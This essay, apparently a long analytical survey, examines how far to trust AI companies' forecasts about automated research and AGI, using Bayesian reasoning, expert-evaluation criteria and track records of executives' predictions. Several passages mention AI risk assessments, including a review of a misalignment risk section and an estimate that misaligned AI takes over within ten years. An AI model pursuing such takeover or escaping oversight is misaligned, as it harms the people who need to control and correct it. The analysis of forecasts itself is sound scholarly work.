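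Sociologists of expectations study how forecasts affect the people who hear them. Their usual example is Moore's law, the engineer Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chipmakers and their equipment suppliers came to plan their products around it, each because it expected the others to. The forecast came true partly because so many companies worked to its timetable. Jens Beckert, another sociologist, argues more generally that investors can't calculate an unknown future and so have to act on an imagined one, which he calls a "fictional expectation".

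In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses this work to explain in five steps why enthusiasm for AGI has lasted so long.

1. Ordinary hype burns out. A new product raises expectations, investors hurry for fear of missing their chance, and disappointment often follows.
2. Vague promises survive better. If a treatment such as insulin fails, everyone can see it. A technology that might do almost anything can always turn out to be useful for something else.
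3. AGI is vague in nine ways. Four concern the technology: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, international rivalry, human survival and ethics.
4. Companies and commentators fill these gaps with "sociotechnical fictions", which are pictures of a future technology that people don't recognise as fiction because they come from scientists and engineers.
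5. Venture capitalists pay to make the pictures real, and their spending makes AGI look closer, which attracts more money. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion to pursue AGI, the largest private funding round in the history of technology.

Belsunces Gonçalves calls the result "deep hype", meaning long-term overpromising about the transformation of civilisation that is almost impossible to check in the present. This hype also gives the companies political power, because politicians start to treat one possible future as the only one. Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, summarises the fifth step in its *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, saying that investment on this scale "both requires this kind of hype and causes it".

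The salesmanship theory explains better than the other two why companies promise paradise and warn of extinction in the same week. Both messages make AGI seem urgent and unavoidable, so it doesn't matter much which one a company chooses. The theory also explains why the predicted arrival of AGI always seems close enough to justify investment now but too distant for anyone to be held to the forecast yet.

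But the paper assumes that AGI is not feasible, which a critic would need to prove. It describes AGI as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", after earlier calling its feasibility controversial. If AGI turns out to be feasible, the same fundraising and speeches will look like ordinary preparation. A smaller weakness is that the paper places the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training six days after a Senate hearing that took place in May.

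The paper also speaks of an "ever-receding technological horizon", but its own evidence counts against this. It notes that in 2011 Shane Legg put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. In December 2025 he gave the same odds and year for minimal AGI. "Minimal" AGI may be an easier target, but his date hasn't moved in fourteen years, and Hassabis's dates have moved closer. OpenAI's March 2028 target and Clark's forecast for the end of that year are also near enough for outsiders to check, provided nobody changes what they mean. OpenAI has already reworded its target several times, and more rewording could turn a dated promise back into deep hype.

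If expectations are this powerful, they also make the forecasts more likely to come true. When people invest because they expect automated research, their money pays for the chips and researchers needed to automate it. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that such fictions help create technologies that don't yet exist. Someone who accepts the theory has a reason to worry about who is choosing the future, but no particular reason to think the forecast dates are too early.

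### Where the best-known critics now stand

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, have moved further than the others. Their 2024 book was called *AI Snake Oil*. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without becoming independent beings. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to AI researchers in Seoul, Narayanan said this framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern.

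In September, Narayanan commented on a chart in which Anthropic rated how far AI had automated the company's research. He doubted that the chart showed an intelligence explosion coming, because handing over tasks is a long way from automating a whole process, which is itself a long way from recursive self-improvement. But he also described a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, as the point where human control could break down, and he thought his note had identified a better target for regulation than most.

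Kapoor and Narayanan have since founded a non-profit laboratory, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. It will regularly test how close AI has come to improving itself. "We take RSI seriously", the three write of recursive self-improvement in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), though in their first test expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and society to change much more slowly. Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, thinks they have conceded too much. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), she asks what changed between "snake oil" and "normal", and denies that AI has started working as advertised.

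In early 2025, as Meta's chief AI scientist, LeCun said that making large language models bigger would not produce human-level AI. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he now runs AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves, and he still considers language models a dead end. Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that AGI was not close, and nothing in his 2026 posts suggests he has softened that view.

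These critics have interests too. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that LeCun was raising $1 billion for his own company, AMI Labs, when he warned that the AI laboratories faced a "big bubble explosion". If investors give up on language models, AMI Labs is an obvious alternative. Narayanan and Kapoor were planning a book on AI as normal technology for 2027, according to their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), and have a new laboratory to fund. Bender and Hanna have a book to sell, and Belsunces Gonçalves openly opposes the politics of Silicon Valley. Anyone who dismisses Amodei because he is selling shares ought to dismiss LeCun as well, and ruling out everyone with an interest would leave almost nobody to consult.

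### What would count against the charge

A motive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false, since even good restaurants have a motive to say that their food is good. The essay *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* describes calling something hype as "at its heart, a technical claim", because it means that the product can't do what the seller promises and won't be able to soon. Someone who calls Clark's forecast hype therefore needs a reason to think that AI won't build its own successor by the end of 2028, and the date of a share filing isn't such a reason. A strong motive does make a statement less informative, though. If Anthropic would have published the same warning whether or not it believed it, outsiders learn nothing from the warning and have to look at other evidence.

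Several of Marcus's sources compared Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, who went to prison for deceiving investors about a blood-testing machine that didn't work. Williams (2026) doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but answers in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the AI companies have built a huge industry on technology that demonstrably works. That makes fraud a poor explanation for the forecasts, though the companies could still be exaggerating.

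The fundraising and advertising arguments also imply opposite behavior, so a critic who holds both can too easily explain whatever a company does. If its public statements are meant to reassure investors, the company should talk about cures before a share sale and keep quiet about extinction, but if danger is good advertising, it should talk about extinction as loudly as it can.

OpenAI and Anthropic made their forecasts more cautious in June 2026, just when bolder ones would have been most useful for raising money. OpenAI reduced its March 2028 goal to something AI "may" be doing on the day it submitted its confidential filing. Anthropic's paper gave no date for AI building AI, though Clark had given one a month earlier. Lawyers may well have been responsible, but the fundraising argument is weak unless forecasts become bolder as a share sale approaches.

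The advertising argument would be much weaker if companies regularly backed their warnings with expensive acts. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its latest model over safety concerns, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The delay looked expensive, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped. Critics can fairly say that investors took the delay as a boast. But Amodei could not have been sure of that reaction beforehand, and share prices move for many reasons. A delay long enough for OpenAI or Google to overtake Anthropic would be much harder to explain as marketing.

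## The case for judging each statement separately

In August 2026 Dario Amodei admitted that talk of AI curing cancer had become a cliché and that most people found it deceptive. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That November, in the video for Anthropic's share sale, he said he expected cancer to be a relic of the past in less than a decade. Someone who either trusts or distrusts Amodei completely will misjudge one of these statements. Some observers prefer to judge each one separately. They would give more weight to the admission, which did him little obvious good, than to the prediction, which he made while selling shares.

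In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt defended a version of this view in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* After examining Amodei's 90% claim, he concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks, even on fairly simple questions of fact. But he believes "specific, precise, and non-speculative claims" in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models, because "there are more mechanisms that prevent falsehoods". Greenblatt is not an AI skeptic, and in the same post he put the chance that misaligned AI takes over the world within ten years at about 20%. Part of his complaint was that Anthropic's plan for preventing disaster depends on people being able to believe what it says about its models.

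People with no technical background can do something similar. In Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts*, the journalist Josh Marshall points out that a slowdown would benefit the leading companies financially, because it would help preserve their lead just as they prepare to sell shares. He still doesn't dismiss their warnings. When he reads that an AI agent had a goal or a strategy, he ignores the humanlike terms and asks what the program did. He concludes that agents do behave in ways their makers can't predict.

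The case for distrusting a company altogether usually rests on its conduct. *What could be more topical on the EAF* presents a critic's argument that investors have too much influence over Anthropic's board, and that the company has never made clear what would persuade it to stop building larger models. The critic also reports that Anthropic's severance agreements contained concealed non-disparagement clauses, and that it backed down only after the public criticised OpenAI for something similar. These are good reasons to doubt Anthropic's promises about its own behaviour, but they have little bearing on whether it measured a test score correctly. The severance clauses are relevant to more than its promises, because outsiders rely partly on former employees to speak up when a company exaggerates.

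### The checks behind a statement

In an interview, an executive may half-remember a number, and nobody can correct it before the audience hears it. A system card goes out under the company's name, so colleagues who know the real figures can object before it is published, and outsiders can object afterwards. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and added a list of corrections the next day. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it had attributed a quotation from an older model to the new one, and had misreported the latest findings of an outside group, Eleos AI Research. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from another outside group, Simula, compared one card with four earlier ones from Anthropic, and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to see how far readers could verify them.

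Anthropic's statements about AI speeding up its research show how much a number can depend on its source. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. They voted with emoji and were rating their own work rather than the company's progress. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had estimated that the overall pace of its research had less than doubled.

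METR also read the private version of the August report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

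The gap between 1.97 and 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the earlier pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Based on METR's public assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it.

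Anthropic's public wording in August was defensible, but it made progress sound slower than the private figures suggested. A reader who discounted the August figure on the assumption that AI companies exaggerate would have moved further from METR's estimate. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, takes such documents seriously but no longer literally, "in either direction". He expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold.

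Greenblatt's reasoning suggests a rough ranking of statements, from the most thoroughly checked to the least:

| Kind of statement | Who might catch a falsehood | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share filing | Lawyers, regulators and investors who can sue | Anthropic "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold |
| System card or risk report | Colleagues and outside reviewers | AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2" |
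| Company blog post | Colleagues and journalists | OpenAI has reached its intern goal |
| Interview or livestream | The interviewer, and viewers afterwards | Altman's first description of the March 2028 goal |
| Casual remark or staff poll | Hardly anyone | Anthropic's staff feel about 12 times faster |

The ranking works much better for facts than for forecasts. Greenblatt limits his trust to non-speculative claims, and any claim about 2028 is speculative, even in a legal filing. Lawyers can protect the company by making a forecast vaguer, but they can't make it more accurate. Checks on what a company publishes also don't address misconceptions it leaves uncorrected. Greenblatt thinks there is a pattern of Anthropic's leaders not correcting misconceptions about the company that suit them, even when some of them know better.

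### How far a statement should change a reader's mind

Bayes' theorem, a basic result in probability, gives a rule for how much any piece of evidence should change someone's beliefs. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 30% means odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

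The prior odds are the reader's odds that the statement is true before hearing it, and the posterior odds are the reader's odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the company is to make the statement if it is true than if it is false.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will be doing research without people by a certain date, and a company then forecasts exactly that. The company would make the forecast with probability 0.9 if it were going to come true, and with probability 0.6 if it weren't, because it wants to please investors. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. The reader's 30% is equivalent to odds of about 0.43 (0.3 divided by 0.7). Multiplying those odds by 1.5 gives about 0.64, which is a probability of about 39%.

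The same calculation is easier to picture with 100 similar cases. The event will happen in 30 of them, and the company forecasts it in 27 of those. The event won't happen in the other 70, but the company still forecasts it in 42 of them. That makes 69 forecasts, of which 27, or 39%, come true.

Now suppose the company makes a statement against its interest, such as telling investors that its research agents have fallen behind a rival's. The reader again starts at 30%. If the statement were true, the company might still prefer to keep quiet, so the probability of its making the statement is 0.6. If it were false, the company would have little reason to make it, so the probability is 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 6, and the reader's estimate rises to 72%. The company is less likely to make this statement than the forecast, whether or not it is true, but the admission is much better evidence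 because only the ratio of the two probabilities matters.

If the company would be just as likely to make its forecast whether it was true or false, the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 30%. People who say "they would say that anyway" often go further and treat the forecast as a reason to believe the opposite, which would make sense only if the company were more likely to make it when it was false.

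OpenAI's June 2026 announcement that AI "may" be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028 could be a statement of that kind, if the question is whether full autonomy will arrive by then. Suppose OpenAI would have chosen such modest wording with probability 0.3 if full autonomy were going to arrive by that date and 0.6 if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, and a reader who had given full autonomy a 30% chance should lower that to about 18%.

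Distant forecasts tend to have likelihood ratios close to 1 even when the speaker is honest, because insiders have to extrapolate to 2028 like everyone else. An engineer can test what a model does now, so an honest statement about its current abilities can have a much higher ratio.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The rule needs probabilities, and a reader has to get them from somewhere. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The philosopher listed five kinds of evidence, all of which apply to company forecasts:

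1. The arguments the experts offer. Laypeople usually can't check the technical premises, but they can notice when one side answers objections and the other doesn't. Clark's forecast deserves more weight if he can explain how AI will learn to choose good research questions, which Anthropic admits is still a weakness.
2. Agreement from other experts. If Hassabis came to share Clark's forecast, that would support it, but only so far as he had reached it by a different route or tested Clark's reasons himself.
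3. Appraisal by third parties, which includes formal credentials. METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best example here.
4. Interests and biases. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies that non-profit organisations sponsored reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies sponsored. A company with shares to sell has a similar reason to prefer an early date.
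5. Track record. Goldman thinks this may be the best evidence of all, because events can turn an expert's question into one that anybody can answer. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. March 2028 could settle OpenAI's forecast in the same way, if the company keeps to one wording.

The value of a third-party review depends heavily on its terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could test its reasoning much better than its facts.

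METR had far better access for its November assessment. Its staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, and METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could still redact confidential information, and that in return METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether any finding depended on the missing material.

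METR has also disagreed with Anthropic. In the spring, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) added that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. These criticisms make METR's agreement on other points more informative, because approval from a reviewer who approved of everything would provide no evidence that a claim was true.

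Goldman warns against simply counting the experts who agree. Suppose ten executives make the same forecast, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If they reached it independently, a reader could multiply the ratios to get about 58, which would raise a 30% estimate to 96%. But if nine of them copied the first, the estimate should rise only to 39%.

Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion, even if he is usually right. The mathematics is the same as before, except that the second person's likelihood ratio has to take the first person's opinion into account:

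P(second agrees, given that the first agrees and the claim is true) ÷ P(second agrees, given that the first agrees and the claim is false)

Someone who copies only 40% of the first person's beliefs still adds no evidence if they copy true and false ones at the same rate. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". To add any, the second person must have some chance of noticing the first person's mistakes, either by using separate evidence or by testing the first person's reasons.

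Forecasters who comment on one another's drafts are only partly independent. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo helped Cotra in 2026, and Greenblatt had thanked Cotra and Kokotajlo for comments on his own post a year earlier. On Goldman's account, their agreement still adds some evidence if they read critically enough to catch errors, but less than agreement among three independent forecasters would. The same applies to employees of one company who have all seen the same internal charts.

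### Objections to the method

Readers don't know the probability that Anthropic would make a given forecast if it were false, and the 0.6 in the example is invented. If the true figure were anywhere from 0.45 to 0.8, a reader who first gave the forecast a 30% chance of being true would raise that to between about 33% and 46%. That range is wide, but it rules out both near-certainty and dismissal.

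Outsiders can sometimes estimate such probabilities from past behaviour. The cancer study partly did this for drug companies by counting how often they published bad news, although the companies may also have sponsored more promising drugs. Somebody could similarly count how often AI companies announce delays and failures as well as successes.

A second objection is that readers can use the method to excuse any prior. After hearing a forecast with a ratio of 1.5, a reader who started at 1% moves to about 1.5%, and one who started at 90% moves to 93%. Both have followed the rule, and they still disagree widely. Either could also choose a ratio that gave the answer they wanted.

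The rule limits this kind of cheating. If the company makes its forecast with probability 0.9 when the forecast is true and 0.6 when it is false, it stays silent with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4. Silence therefore has a ratio of 0.25, and a reader who would go up from 30% to 39% on hearing the forecast has to go down to about 10% on not hearing it. Nobody can count both the forecast and its absence as support for the same view. Critics who blame bold forecasts on fundraising and cautious ones on lawyers have to decide in advance which they expect more often. The starting figure of 30% has to come from other evidence, such as how similar forecasts have turned out, because the rule can't supply it.

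In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy agrees that Goldman's criteria pick out good experts, but doubts that laypeople can apply them without already being experts. A well-prepared debater can sound better than a scientist who is right. Each side in a long dispute accuses the other of having financial motives. Even deciding how much scientists ought to depend on one another's work takes detailed knowledge of the field.

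Track records have the same problem. Levy points out that when new brake pads work well, this shows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the car needed them. Similarly, OpenAI's success with its research intern shows that it met its own goal, but not that the goal was a good measure of progress towards an automated researcher. Levy thinks people mostly use Goldman's criteria to extend the trust they already have to new sources. A reader who believes Anthropic's figures because METR checked them, and believes METR because respected researchers do, fits this description.

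Levy is right about much of the technical evidence. METR said that Anthropic's redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". But some useful questions don't require any knowledge of machine learning. Anyone can find out whether a company had a veto over its reviewer, whether it corrected a mistake and whether it changed the wording of a goal before the deadline. The answers help to show which statements deserve a likelihood ratio well above 1, though they don't establish whether AI will build its own successor by the end of 2028.

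## How accurate past forecasts have been

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. This forecast was easier to test than most by company leaders, because it gave a number and a short deadline and Anthropic could check the result in its own files. Yet months after the deadline, Amodei and his critics still disagreed about whether it had come true.

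### Ninety percent of the code

Asked about jobs in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all" of it. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, settle the overall design and judge whether it was secure.

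He made the first prediction much more firmly than the second. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code between June and September 2025, but said only that it "may" be writing essentially all code by March 2026, which no outcome could contradict.

Amodei also didn't say whose code he meant. He was talking about the job market, so most listeners took him to mean software in general, and on that reading he was badly wrong. When the six months ran out, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* cited executives' figures for the share of code written by AI: more than 25% at Google and 20% to 30% at Microsoft, both several months old. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) put the share at most other businesses at 20% to 40%. A study in *Science* that month found that AI had written about 29% of the American code it sampled, according to Nolan (2026) in *Top engineers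 at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*.

On a more charitable reading, Amodei meant only code at Anthropic. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied, "On many teams, not uniformly", but journalists mostly repeated his first answer.

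Ryan Greenblatt looked into the claim that month for Redwood Research and concluded that it was false. He estimated that AI was writing closer to 50% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its shared code. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if he included single-use scripts. Greenblatt relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders couldn't check his estimate either.

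More figures followed, and they are hard to compare because the speakers rarely said what they were counting.

| Date | Source | AI's share of Anthropic's code | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before late February 2025 | Anthropic | Low single digits | Merged lines |
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" | Unstated |
| October 2025 | Amodei | 90% "on many teams" | Unstated |
| October 2025 | Greenblatt | About 50% | Merged lines |
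| January 2026 | Boris Cherny, head of the coding tool Claude Code | "Pretty much 100%" | Unstated |
| January 2026 | Anthropic spokesperson | 70% to 90% | Unstated |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | More than 80% | Merged lines |

Cherny's figure and the spokesperson's appeared in the same article. Anthropic later explained in a footnote that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covered only merged lines. The company thinks 80% is somewhat low, because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and because the other 20% includes files that other software generated.

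Greenblatt had guessed in October that Anthropic would reach 90% between nine and fifteen months after the forecast, or from December 2025 to June 2026. That now looks about right. Amodei was therefore wrong about the date, probably by three to nine months, and right that Claude was about to take over most of the typing. Anybody who had expected the share to be 20% by the spring of 2026 would have been much further out. (Lines of code are a poor measure of how much work gets done, whoever writes them.)

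Greenblatt also tried to work out how much credit a skeptic deserved. He read Amodei as giving a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, and so a 35% chance of missing it. Greenblatt thought his own forecast would have scored "a little over 1 bit" better than Amodei's, which means he would have given the miss slightly more than twice the probability Amodei did, or just over 70%. That is a likelihood ratio of only about 2, so this one miss should make a reader only somewhat less confident in Amodei. Greenblatt was also reconstructing his odds after the event, because he had predicted that Amodei would be wrong but hadn't written down a full set of probabilities.

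He was more worried that Amodei wouldn't admit the miss, and Amodei hasn't done so clearly. In early 2026, in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said his prediction "happened, at least at some places" and called it "a very weak criterion". He complained that people thought he meant companies would need 90% fewer engineers, which he never said. The complaint is fair, but he called the criterion weak only after the deadline had passed. He later wrote more carefully, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI models were "writing most of the code at major AI companies". According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given a similar figure for his own company in April, although he was counting code that AI had written or helped to write.

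### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's claim in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern is harder to assess, because the company judged its own success and changed the wording along the way. In an October 2025 livestream (OpenAI, 2025), Jakub Pachocki spoke of "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a lot of computing power. Sam Altman thought it "plausible" that OpenAI would have one by the following September. When OpenAI declared success, it required only that an intern complete well-defined tasks, some of them a few days long.

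Pachocki's original test was whether researchers got faster, while the later definition is about what kind of task the system can do. An agent could meet the later definition without making researchers faster if it finished three-day tasks so unreliably that checking them took longer than doing them. An agent that saved researchers hours on small jobs but never managed a long one would meet only the original test.

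OpenAI reported that by mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Researchers were each running more experiments on average than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown a lot. OpenAI based its claim that research itself was going faster mainly on an "impression many of us have internally".

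There is less evidence on long tasks. The agents' success rates, as judged by an AI classifier, generally rose between January and July. But a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI gave no intervention rate for tasks equivalent to a few days of skilled work, which are several times longer.

OpenAI probably met the goal as Pachocki first put it on the livestream, since "meaningfully accelerate" is easy to satisfy and its researchers were choosing to spend hundreds of dollars a day on agents. It is unclear whether OpenAI met the stricter version, in which the intern handles whole packages of work and proposes the next experiment. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) suggests a better test, which is whether OpenAI starts releasing better models faster than before. METR measured something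 close to this at Anthropic in November, but its findings don't cover OpenAI.

Even a clear success would be weaker evidence of OpenAI's judgement than a correct forecast of something outside its control, because a company that is falling behind on a goal can put more people and chips into it or settle on an easier definition. It can still fail. Altman told viewers of the livestream, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before", without saying which ones.

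### Other forecasts by company leaders

The table grades each forecast on the speaker's own words, because later reports often sharpen them.

| Speaker | Date | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, DeepMind | 2011 | A 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | Open |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure" | Missed. Tesla began a small service in one city in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
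| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | In 2025 the first AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change what companies produce | Agents arrived on time; most of the effect came later |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | January 2025 | "Probably in 2025", an AI that can work as a mid-level engineer | Several months early |
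| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Open, and unlikely |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | AI may make small discoveries in 2026 and big ones in 2028 | Too cautious |

Only two of the forecasts clearly failed, and both were Musk's. Amodei had as much reason as anyone to announce that AGI had arrived, but in early 2026 he told Patel, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI". Musk's robotaxi forecast was unhedged and wrong by a factor of far more than a thousand.

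Altman's forecast about agents could hardly have been wrong, because he wrote only that they "may" join the workforce. OpenAI's researchers are a reasonable test of the stronger claim that agents would change what companies produce, since they had the best access to the company's tools. At the start of 2026, the median researcher there was still using coding agents "only in modest amounts". By August, the median researcher was using them every day, so Altman's forecast was about half a year early.

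Zuckerberg said only that an AI could do the work of a mid-level engineer, though reporters turned this into a prediction that AI would replace engineers. Mid-level engineers usually receive a goal and decide for themselves how to reach it. At Anthropic, Claude succeeded at roughly a quarter of the most open-ended coding tasks in late 2025 and at 76% of them by May 2026. Another Claude model graded the work, so the exact figures are somewhat suspect, but they suggest that Zuckerberg's forecast was also about half a year too early, at least if a rival company's model counts.

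Altman's forecast about discoveries is the exception. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a major discovery. Altman was talking about OpenAI's systems, and Claude is a rival's, but as a forecast for AI in general, his date was about two years too late.

Legg has not changed his date, and he may turn out to be right, but a single 50% forecast is little evidence of how well he forecasts, whether or not it comes true.

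### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI became firmer and then softer again. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that such systems could arrive as early as 2026 but might take "much longer", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it "expected" them in late 2026 or early 2027. That month Amodei gave the Council on Foreign Relations a looser estimate of "two years, three years, maybe four years", with 70% or 80% confidence, which would put the date between March 2027 and March 2029. By early 2026 he was calling 2026 or 2027 a "hunch" and said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two.

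Anthropic's letter to the White House appears to commit the company to a window of a few months. Amodei's spoken estimates were always wider, so the two can't both be the company's best guess.

The company never said exactly what would count as a miss, so Greenblatt did it instead in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, in November 2025. He proposed that powerful AI should be able to:

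- automate AI research fully or almost fully, at least as fast as people would do it
- do nearly all the research that any one company or laboratory in most scientific fields could do remotely
- do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely.

If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he would call the forecast false. He gave the forecast a 6% chance of coming true.

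He then worked backwards to see what would have to happen first, using a compressed version of the timetable in the scenario *AI 2027*. By September 2026, AI would have to complete most engineering tasks that take a good engineer many months. By December, it would have to automate research engineering almost completely. When September came, OpenAI was celebrating a system that could do tasks of a few days, and people were still guiding it through many shorter ones. Anthropic itself wrote in June that AI might manage tasks lasting weeks in 2027.

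AI already meets part of Anthropic's description. Amodei's original essay required a system that could prove unsolved theorems, and Claude has proved one of the most famous. The description also requires AI to do everything a person can do through a computer, better than the most capable people in the world, and nobody at Anthropic says that Claude can do that.

In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer and that companies must slow down. If Anthropic does slow down and powerful AI doesn't arrive by July 2027, Amodei could say that he was right about the technology but chose to delay it. That might be true, but it would be much easier to believe if Anthropic said now what it would expect without a slowdown.

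### How the cautious did

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict events connected with AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects and others were superforecasters, people who have been unusually good at predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks their predictions on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had an answer. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI went on to do.

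| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The superforecasters had given the Olympiad result about a 1-in-43 chance. The other three results also exceeded their expectations, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. Both groups were too optimistic about clean energy, so general caution about technology doesn't explain the errors either. They expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did.

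An earlier experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt found the same bias. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI experts and superforecasters both put far too little probability on the progress that AI made on the MATH benchmark. By the second year the AI experts had largely corrected this but the superforecasters still underestimated progress, so general forecasting skill evidently doesn't make up for not knowing the field.

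Individual forecasters in the institute's tournament also failed to beat a formula that extended the existing trend. The formula did well across all 38 questions partly because many of them concerned things that change slowly. Its success is therefore little evidence about whether fast trends will continue, including the exponential curves with which Amodei often begins his predictions.

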